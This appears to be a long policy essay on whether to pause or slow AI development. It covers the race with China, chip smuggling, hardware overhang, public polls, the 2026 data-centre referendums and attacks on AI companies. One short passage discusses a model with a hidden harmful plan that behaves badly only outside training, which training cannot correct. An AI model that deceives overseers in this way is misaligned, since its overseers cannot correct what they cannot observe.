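The usual objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would take the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds by comparing costs. It estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one or two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 was forecast to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. The essay estimates that complying with the main proposed safety laws, including staff time and delays, would add about 1 percent to training costs. Tougher rules later might raise that to 2 percent, which would reduce America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

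Selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage. The essay cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and allowing direct sales would cut it to about twice. Yet David Sacks, who fiercely opposes safety rules because, he argues, America must win the race, also worked to loosen chip controls.

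This is a good defence of testing rules but not of a pause. By the essay's own figures, a law that stopped American companies for two years would use up the entire lead.

By late 2026, the American lead over China in models was also much shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes the democracies' advantage in computing power as substantial. An analysis cited in that paper and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* puts the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. But in December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three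 months behind the best public American models. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, to data centres abroad that Chinese companies can use, and to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from tighter controls on them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* offers the simpler explanation that China has far fewer chips overall but enough to match a leading American training run if it concentrates them. The think tank expects this to get harder, because a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

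With a gap of three months, an American company acting alone can wait for weeks, as Anthropic has done, but not for years. This kind of pause, in which the leader uses up some of its lead, is short because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom regards it as the least dangerous kind for the same reason.

A pause by all American companies might shorten their lead over Chinese laboratories by less than the length of the pause. To the extent that Chinese laboratories keep up by distilling American models, they would have nothing new to copy and would depend more on their own chips. Nobody knows how much this would slow them down. A government that wanted to find out without risking much of the lead could begin with a pause of two or three months.

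PauseAI avoids the problem by asking for a treaty that China would sign too. Each country would be tempted to cheat, so the treaty would need inspectors and perhaps chips that report their location. Safety advocates already want such chips, which would also help stop smuggling. China may have less to lose from a treaty than Americans assume. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that Chinese leaders don't really expect superintelligence and plan to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories and drones. That claim rests mostly on private conversations, though, and a government can change its plans quickly when a rival's models improve.

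### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

Chips would keep improving during a pause in training. When the pause ended, companies could use all the improvements at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. AI systems would then be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. Belrose thinks nearly all the danger from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because people normally use well-tested models to check slightly stronger ones.

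AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The nearest was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963. War had diverted the engineers, and when jet engines became available to private buyers, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years, though it still didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Alcohol in the United States is another possible case, because industry improved a great deal during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. But Americans drank less after Prohibition ended than before it began, and we would expect them to have drunk more if alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

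AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented students leave a field that might face another ban. Chipmakers would have less reason to improve AI chips if their biggest customers stopped buying. Even advocates of nuclear power hope only that lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper. If progress had been accumulating since the 1960s, they should expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper.

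The search for precedents is useful but can't settle the matter, because few of those technologies relied on an input that improved as quickly as AI chips do. Estimates of the jump also vary widely. Belrose's doubling time implies a factor of only 2.3 after three years, while a commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* multiplied several trends together and got 32,000. The post itself distinguishes two conclusions that people often confuse, that a jump might make a pause harmful overall and that it might only cancel part of the benefit. A factor of two or three supports only the second conclusion.

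Opponents of a pause sometimes warn that it would end in a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and also that it would never end. Bostrom lists both outcomes among the ways a pause could go wrong. Only one can happen, but a pause might carry some risk of each. Slowing training without stopping it would reduce both risks, since companies would keep using new chips as they arrived.

### Whether research would move to less careful developers

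Belrose's other main objection is that a pause would, in practice, cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would work remotely for laboratories in countries outside the agreement, whose governments would offer money to attract them. Some companies would train illegally on rented foreign computers. Others would exploit the legal definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building a model small enough to escape the rules but more efficient in its use of computing power. Bostrom adds that a pause might exempt national security work, and that this could shift research from civilian companies to the military, where there would be less transparency and democratic oversight.

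Researchers can move abroad more easily than the equipment they need. The best chips depend on a handful of companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A laboratory that moved to a country without rules would still need tens of thousands of those chips, and a few allied governments could refuse to supply them. Chinese laboratories have evaded such controls by using smuggled chips and renting data centres abroad, which has let them follow closely behind the frontier but not overtake it. Evasion would matter more in a long pause, because improved chips and methods would make the equipment for a given model cheaper and easier to hide.

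Belrose also predicted in 2023 that a pause would ruin safety research by restricting it to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could "already align pretty well". Before large language models, safety researchers had relied on theory and toy experiments, with poor results. Belrose's argument against pausing in 2023 has held up, and Amodei now makes a similar one. It is less convincing as an argument against pausing in late 2026, because researchers have much stronger models to study, and those models do things their developers don't want.

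Belrose was also too confident in claiming that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model after each attempt, would detect a secret plan to kill people and almost certainly weaken it. The method changes whatever affects the model's score. If a model behaves badly only outside training, its score gives the method nothing to correct.

Belrose wouldn't support even a global pause, because enforcing one would require a world authority so powerful that it might become a permanent tyranny. That risk is real for a ban without an end date, especially once dangerous models can run on ordinary computers, since inspectors would then have to search private homes. The risk is much smaller for an agreement to inspect a few hundred large data centres for two years.

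### Whether rules would entrench the largest companies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, argues that safety rules could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, whoever is allowed to build it will have enormous power over everyone else, and the essay warns that this imbalance could destroy society. The warning covers any law that tries to make the models themselves safe, but not laws about how people use them. Quintin Pope, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, argued that AI concentrates power by default and that governments should avoid making this worse.

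At present, the cost of chips does more than rules to keep small companies from building frontier models. A start-up that can't raise billions of dollars for chips won't build one whether or not testing costs another $25 million. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. Rules do more to entrench large companies when they apply to everyone who uses AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the example of Colorado's 2024 law, under which schools, hospitals and small businesses that made decisions with AI had to assess it every year for discrimination. A small clinic that can't employ lawyers for this, as a large company can, may give up using AI.

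A slowdown could weaken the leading companies or protect them, depending on its form. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability, those behind can catch up. If a law stops only some of the leading companies, the rest pull further ahead. If companies are allowed to train stronger models but not release them, they keep the benefits while the public gets older models. This comes closest to what fast.ai feared, and it would be hard for outsiders to detect without inspectors inside the companies.

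Open-weight models pose the hardest choice. They let universities, small firms and poorer countries use strong AI without a large company's permission, which is the best protection against the imbalance that fast.ai describes. But nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks and other security tasks. If a government holds back a dangerous closed model but leaves open ones alone, anyone may be able to download an equally dangerous one within about half a year. If it restricts open models too, it gains more time but gives licensed companies more of the power that fast.ai warned about. A temporary limit on releasing only the most dangerous open models would give those companies less additional power, provided the government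 used the time to repair the software those models could attack.

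## Public opposition to AI and the alliances it has produced

Governments are unlikely to keep limits on AI in place for long unless voters want them. In the United States most adults now say AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of towns turned against data centres. Most of these people object to something narrower than technological progress, although an accelerationist might call them all decels. A concession that satisfied one group would often do nothing for another.

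### What the polls asked

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for a single party, so the Republican majority is less certain than the Democratic one.

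Roser (2026) compared five other surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join online sometimes give absurd results. The table shows three of the five alongside the AP-NORC question.

| Poll of US adults | Subject of the question | More worried | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
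| AP-NORC, September 2026 (2,140 people) | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Pew, June 2026 (3,488) | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 (1,397) | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, October 2026 (2,545) | AI's effect on society (strongest answers only) | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |

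The size of the favourable group depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and only 9 percent were mainly excited. In Quinnipiac's poll only about a tenth avoided taking a side, and the favourable share was almost four times Pew's. The worried outnumber the favourable in both polls. In Pew's, their lead has grown from about two to one in 2021, when the question was first asked with slightly different wording, to more than five to one now.

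In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 percent believe there is such a risk. That is true only in a weak sense, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks very unlikely, and the question suggests the danger to people who may never have considered it. The survey also found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt each other, and that 86 percent favour independent safety standards for AI companies.

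None of these questions measures support for a pause. A respondent who says "too fast" may want laboratories to stop training models, or may only want Congress to act faster. The pollsters didn't say how long a halt would last, what it would cost, or whether China would join it, and these details could change the answers a lot. A September survey came closer. Its headline finding, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That seems nearer to Dario Amodei's pacing than to the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want, though few respondents probably had either plan in mind.

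The polls show even less about techno-pessimism, because they cover AI, not technology as a whole. CBS News found optimism about AI's scientific advances alongside fear for jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the same mixture in its title. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About half wanted technological innovation to be a high priority, a view that a committed techno-pessimist would be unlikely to share.

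Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. Respondents in Asia and Latin America lean towards excitement, while those in Europe and North America lean towards nervousness. On average, 49 percent think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, and 39 percent disagree. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be richer and more urban than the general population. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. A government that wanted a worldwide treaty to slow AI would have to persuade people in many countries where feelings about AI are mostly positive.

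### The campaign against data centres

American opinion has turned against data centres in little more than a year. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent would welcome one nearby. In August 2026, a survey by the news site Heatmap found 75 percent opposed to one where they live, and an NBC News exit poll that November found 76 percent of voters opposed. The questions weren't identical, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

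Electricity bills are the complaint that canvassers hear most often. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, who says residents raise utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on a door. Other complaints concern water, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators.

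Many opponents are also angry about money and about who made the decision. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural counties had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while it closed their schools. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not learn which company is coming until the council has begun to negotiate. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups challenged both the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. Mahoney traces much of the national campaign to that dispute. He describes its aim as both protection from the sites' fumes and a real say in whether they get built at all.

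Supporters answer that data centres bring investment, tax revenue and jobs. The tax revenue can be substantial for a small town that hasn't waived it through incentives. The jobs are mostly in construction, since a finished data centre needs few staff for its size.

State governments have been slower to act than towns. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, observed that communities were turning to ballot measures instead. In September 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits.

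Local moratoriums can fail when the developer doesn't need the town's permission. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a data centre in Ypsilanti that will support nuclear weapons research. In August 2026 the local board unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on large electrical works, and the water board refused to serve data centres for up to a year. The university has since confirmed that it will build, according to "Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI", an *In These Times* article by two of the campaigners.

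### What the 47 votes decided

The law professor Aziz Huq sees the local referendums as part of a broad, national and bipartisan reaction. In *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, he writes that voters rejected new data centre construction in 46 of the 47 referendums. His total matches the count by Ballotpedia, a non-partisan election encyclopedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes held on 3 November and all six held earlier in the year.

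"Rejected construction" is too strong a description of many of them, however. The 41 November votes did quite different things:

| Result of the vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Halted development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Refused land or terms for particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
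| Added zoning rules, a public vote or a financial guarantee | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Gave advice against data centres, with no legal force | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Turned down an extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota |

By this count, 26 of the 40 victories stopped or paused some construction, five made it harder, and nine were only advisory. The single defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, is also ambiguous, because the proposed review covered other industries as well. In one of the earlier votes, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by 66 to 34 percent to require public approval for large tax-financing districts, which cities use to fund data centres among other things, but they didn't reject any construction. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted 86 to 14 percent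 for a permanent ban on data centres, although at least one project was almost ready to build.

The 46 wins are also weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem. The votes took place mainly in small and rural communities, and citizens began more than half of the November measures by petition, which they are most likely to do where a project is already unpopular. The total also excludes petitions that never reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes one in Joplin, Missouri, that collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed, and another in Independence, Missouri, that a judge kept off the ballot. The exit poll is better evidence, and it points the same way.

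### Wilmington, Ohio, from proposal to vote

In Wilmington, a small city in south-western Ohio, a developer proposed a $6 billion data centre, and the city rezoned four parcels of land for it from rural residential to light industrial. Residents then formed a group, Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development, and by February 2026 were collecting signatures to put the rezoning to a vote.

The petitioners needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of the turnout of about 3,200 in the last election for governor. On 20 March they handed in 1,529, nearly half of that turnout. A few dedicated activists would have struggled to collect that many without wider sympathy. On 3 November voters defeated all four rezonings.

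The result keeps those four parcels residential but doesn't ban data centres elsewhere in Wilmington. The vote also didn't measure residents' opinions of AI. A resident who uses a chatbot every day and one who fears extinction could both have voted no because they wanted to keep the fields.

### How far it decided elections

Democrats who campaigned against the data centre building boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on the same day. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents voted to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

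Piqua is the clearest case, because the officials' support for the data centre was the issue. The evidence from statewide races is weaker. A lifelong Democrat can truthfully say in an exit poll that data centres were a major factor without having considered voting Republican. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, thinks the revolt mattered, but he also lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. Comparing the swing in counties with and without a planned data centre would be a better test than an exit poll.

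Republicans were worried before the election. In August the party's Senate campaign arm sent AI companies a memo about Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whose opponent, Sherrod Brown, was calling him "the face of data centers". *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the memo's warning that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one". Husted did lose. The campaign arm wanted the companies to repair the industry's image in Ohio, so it had a reason to exaggerate the threat. But politicians act on their beliefs about why colleagues lost, even when those beliefs are wrong.

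State restrictions on data centres could slow AI development considerably. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to impose them hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If even a third of that capacity came two years late, the delay would probably slow AI companies more than Anthropic's six-week postponement. But developers can move to more permissive states or abroad, so the final effect may be much smaller.

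### Who or what started the backlash

Brian Merchant, the historian of the Luddites, thinks a mass popular movement is under way. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, Merchant (2026) treats hostility to data centres, Flock's roadside number-plate cameras and Meta's camera glasses as signs of anger at what large technology companies are trying to build. In Ohio, a grand jury declined to indict a man whom a camera had recorded destroying Flock equipment, a sign of local sympathy similar to that shown to the frame-breakers of 1812.

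People in the industry have offered other explanations. In the spring, some executives regretted that companies had not told the public how useful AI could be. By August, according to Merchant, many were instead calling the campaign a Chinese-funded "psy-op", or psychological manipulation. Some accelerationists blame safety organisations for frightening people, much as David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

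Poor communication by itself explains little of the public's opposition to AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened, and people who use a product don't depend on advertisements to learn what it does. Familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people in comparisons across countries either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". National averages can't show whether the daily users are the fearful ones, but they give some reason to doubt that people would relax once they tried a chatbot.

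Safety groups have probably had some influence on the fear of extinction, since few people would have arrived at it alone. The heads of AI companies have reinforced it by issuing the same warning for years. But the main complaints about data centres are bills, water and noise, which safety groups have seldom campaigned on. Pew's respondents were already twice as likely to be worried as excited in 2021, before ChatGPT came out and before most of them could have heard of AI safety.

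Merchant's opponents, as he quotes them, don't supply the evidence needed to support the charge of foreign manipulation. A foreign government may well spread angry posts about American data centres, because it costs little and could slow a rival. But saying that a government amplified the campaign is a much weaker claim than saying that it started it. The valid signatures on the Wilmington petition had to come from local voters, not bots.

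Merchant's account fits the evidence best, but although he has shown that the opinion is widespread, far fewer people take part in organised action. The campaigners in *In These Times* count more than 40 protests in August 2026, with more than a thousand participants in total. Over 300 of those people were at one rally in New York, so most of the other protests must have been small. Merchant may also be grouping together people who dislike his three targets for unrelated reasons. Someone can object to police cameras on privacy grounds and still welcome a data centre that pays for a new school.

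### Where the opponents work together and where they part

Opponents of AI companies have worked together best when they only had to block a proposal. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to prevent states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, trade unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups all objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. These groups didn't have to agree on what a state law should contain. A union could want protection against automated firing while a safety group wanted tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, because defeating the measure left states free to require both.

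Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Opposition to data centres has also united people who agree on little else. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shares left-wing organisers' concern about rising electricity rates, and both socialists and small-government conservatives object to tax breaks for large companies.

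The AP-NORC poll indicates which issues would divide such an alliance. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but that they disagree on whether environmental harm and competition with other countries should be priorities. A campaign about bills and jobs can therefore recruit from both parties, but one about carbon emissions will lose many Republicans, and one that dismisses the race with China may lose them too.

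Trade unions are divided over AI by occupation. Construction unions have generally supported data centres, which give electricians and pipefitters years of well-paid work. Unions whose members fear replacement, such as the screenwriters' union, have more reason to want AI slowed, but they bargain over its use and would gain little from a ban on data centres. Gavin Mueller's account of workers resisting machines together doesn't fit the AI industry, because some workers are paid to build the infrastructure that threatens other workers' jobs.

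Safety advocates and local campaigners share only some aims. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Construction could then resume however dangerous AI models had become. A company whose models passed every safety test could still drain a town's reservoir. One of the largest Texas sites, the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, is meant mostly for Anthropic, the company that talks most about slowing down, but people living nearby have as much reason to complain as those near any other data centre.

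Safety advocates disagree about whether to join campaigns against data centres. Those who want to limit the computing power available for training have a reason to welcome any delay, but others, who want inspectors to watch a few large sites, may fear that local bans will push construction into countries with less oversight. Left-wing critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have a different reason to avoid such alliances, because they think talk of superintelligence serves as advertising for the companies' products.

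Conservatives are split too. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI because he fears that China would gain, while many Republican voters and some Republican senators want more restraint. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies the accelerationists' insult to their own candidate and argues that his supporters in the industry have harmed their own interests. It uses "decel" in Noah Smith's broad sense, and the label doesn't make Trump an ally of the people in Wilmington or of PauseAI.

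Many campaigners would also reject the label. The two campaigners writing in *In These Times* say they are "not afraid of AI or technology" but object to the version that large companies are selling. Kate Devlin of King's College London, who leads an institute that has studied resistance to AI, calls herself a tech optimist until she has to explain AI's dark side to an audience. In *Down with AI doom* (2026), she reports that 70 percent of the people her institute surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. She objects that people have no say in how companies shape it, and a slower rollout without consultation would not change that.

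Many people in the United States are decelerationists about AI if the word covers anyone who thinks it is moving too fast, but they don't yet form a movement with a shared programme. Huq thinks local campaigns should build towards national regulation. In an essay first published in Jacobin, he calls on states to make technology companies pay the social costs of their data centres. That demand could hold much of the alliance together because it is about money. The higher costs would slow AI only as far as they deterred companies from building, and investors who expect enormous profits may pay them anyway.

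### Threats and attacks

A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man previously associated with Stop AI, a small protest group, might want to hurt them. Stop AI said it had alerted the police and AI companies itself, and restated its commitment to non-violence.

Two attacks followed in April 2026. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Days later a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Neither attack injured anyone. The Indianapolis note suggests a motive but doesn't connect the attacker with any organisation. Prosecutors alleged that the man arrested in the San Francisco case was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. He had posted on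 PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

Some accelerationists argue that anyone who says AI will kill everybody must expect a follower to turn violent. Predictions of extinction may attract desperate people, which gives organisations a reason to watch their forums and to say plainly that violence is wrong and would wreck their cause. But that risk has no bearing on whether the predictions are true. By the same reasoning, doctors shouldn't warn about a deadly product in case somebody attacks its manufacturer. Nearly all opposition in 2026 took the form of petitions, council meetings, marches and votes, along with some peaceful lawbreaking, such as the August protest at OpenAI's Washington office that ended in arrests.
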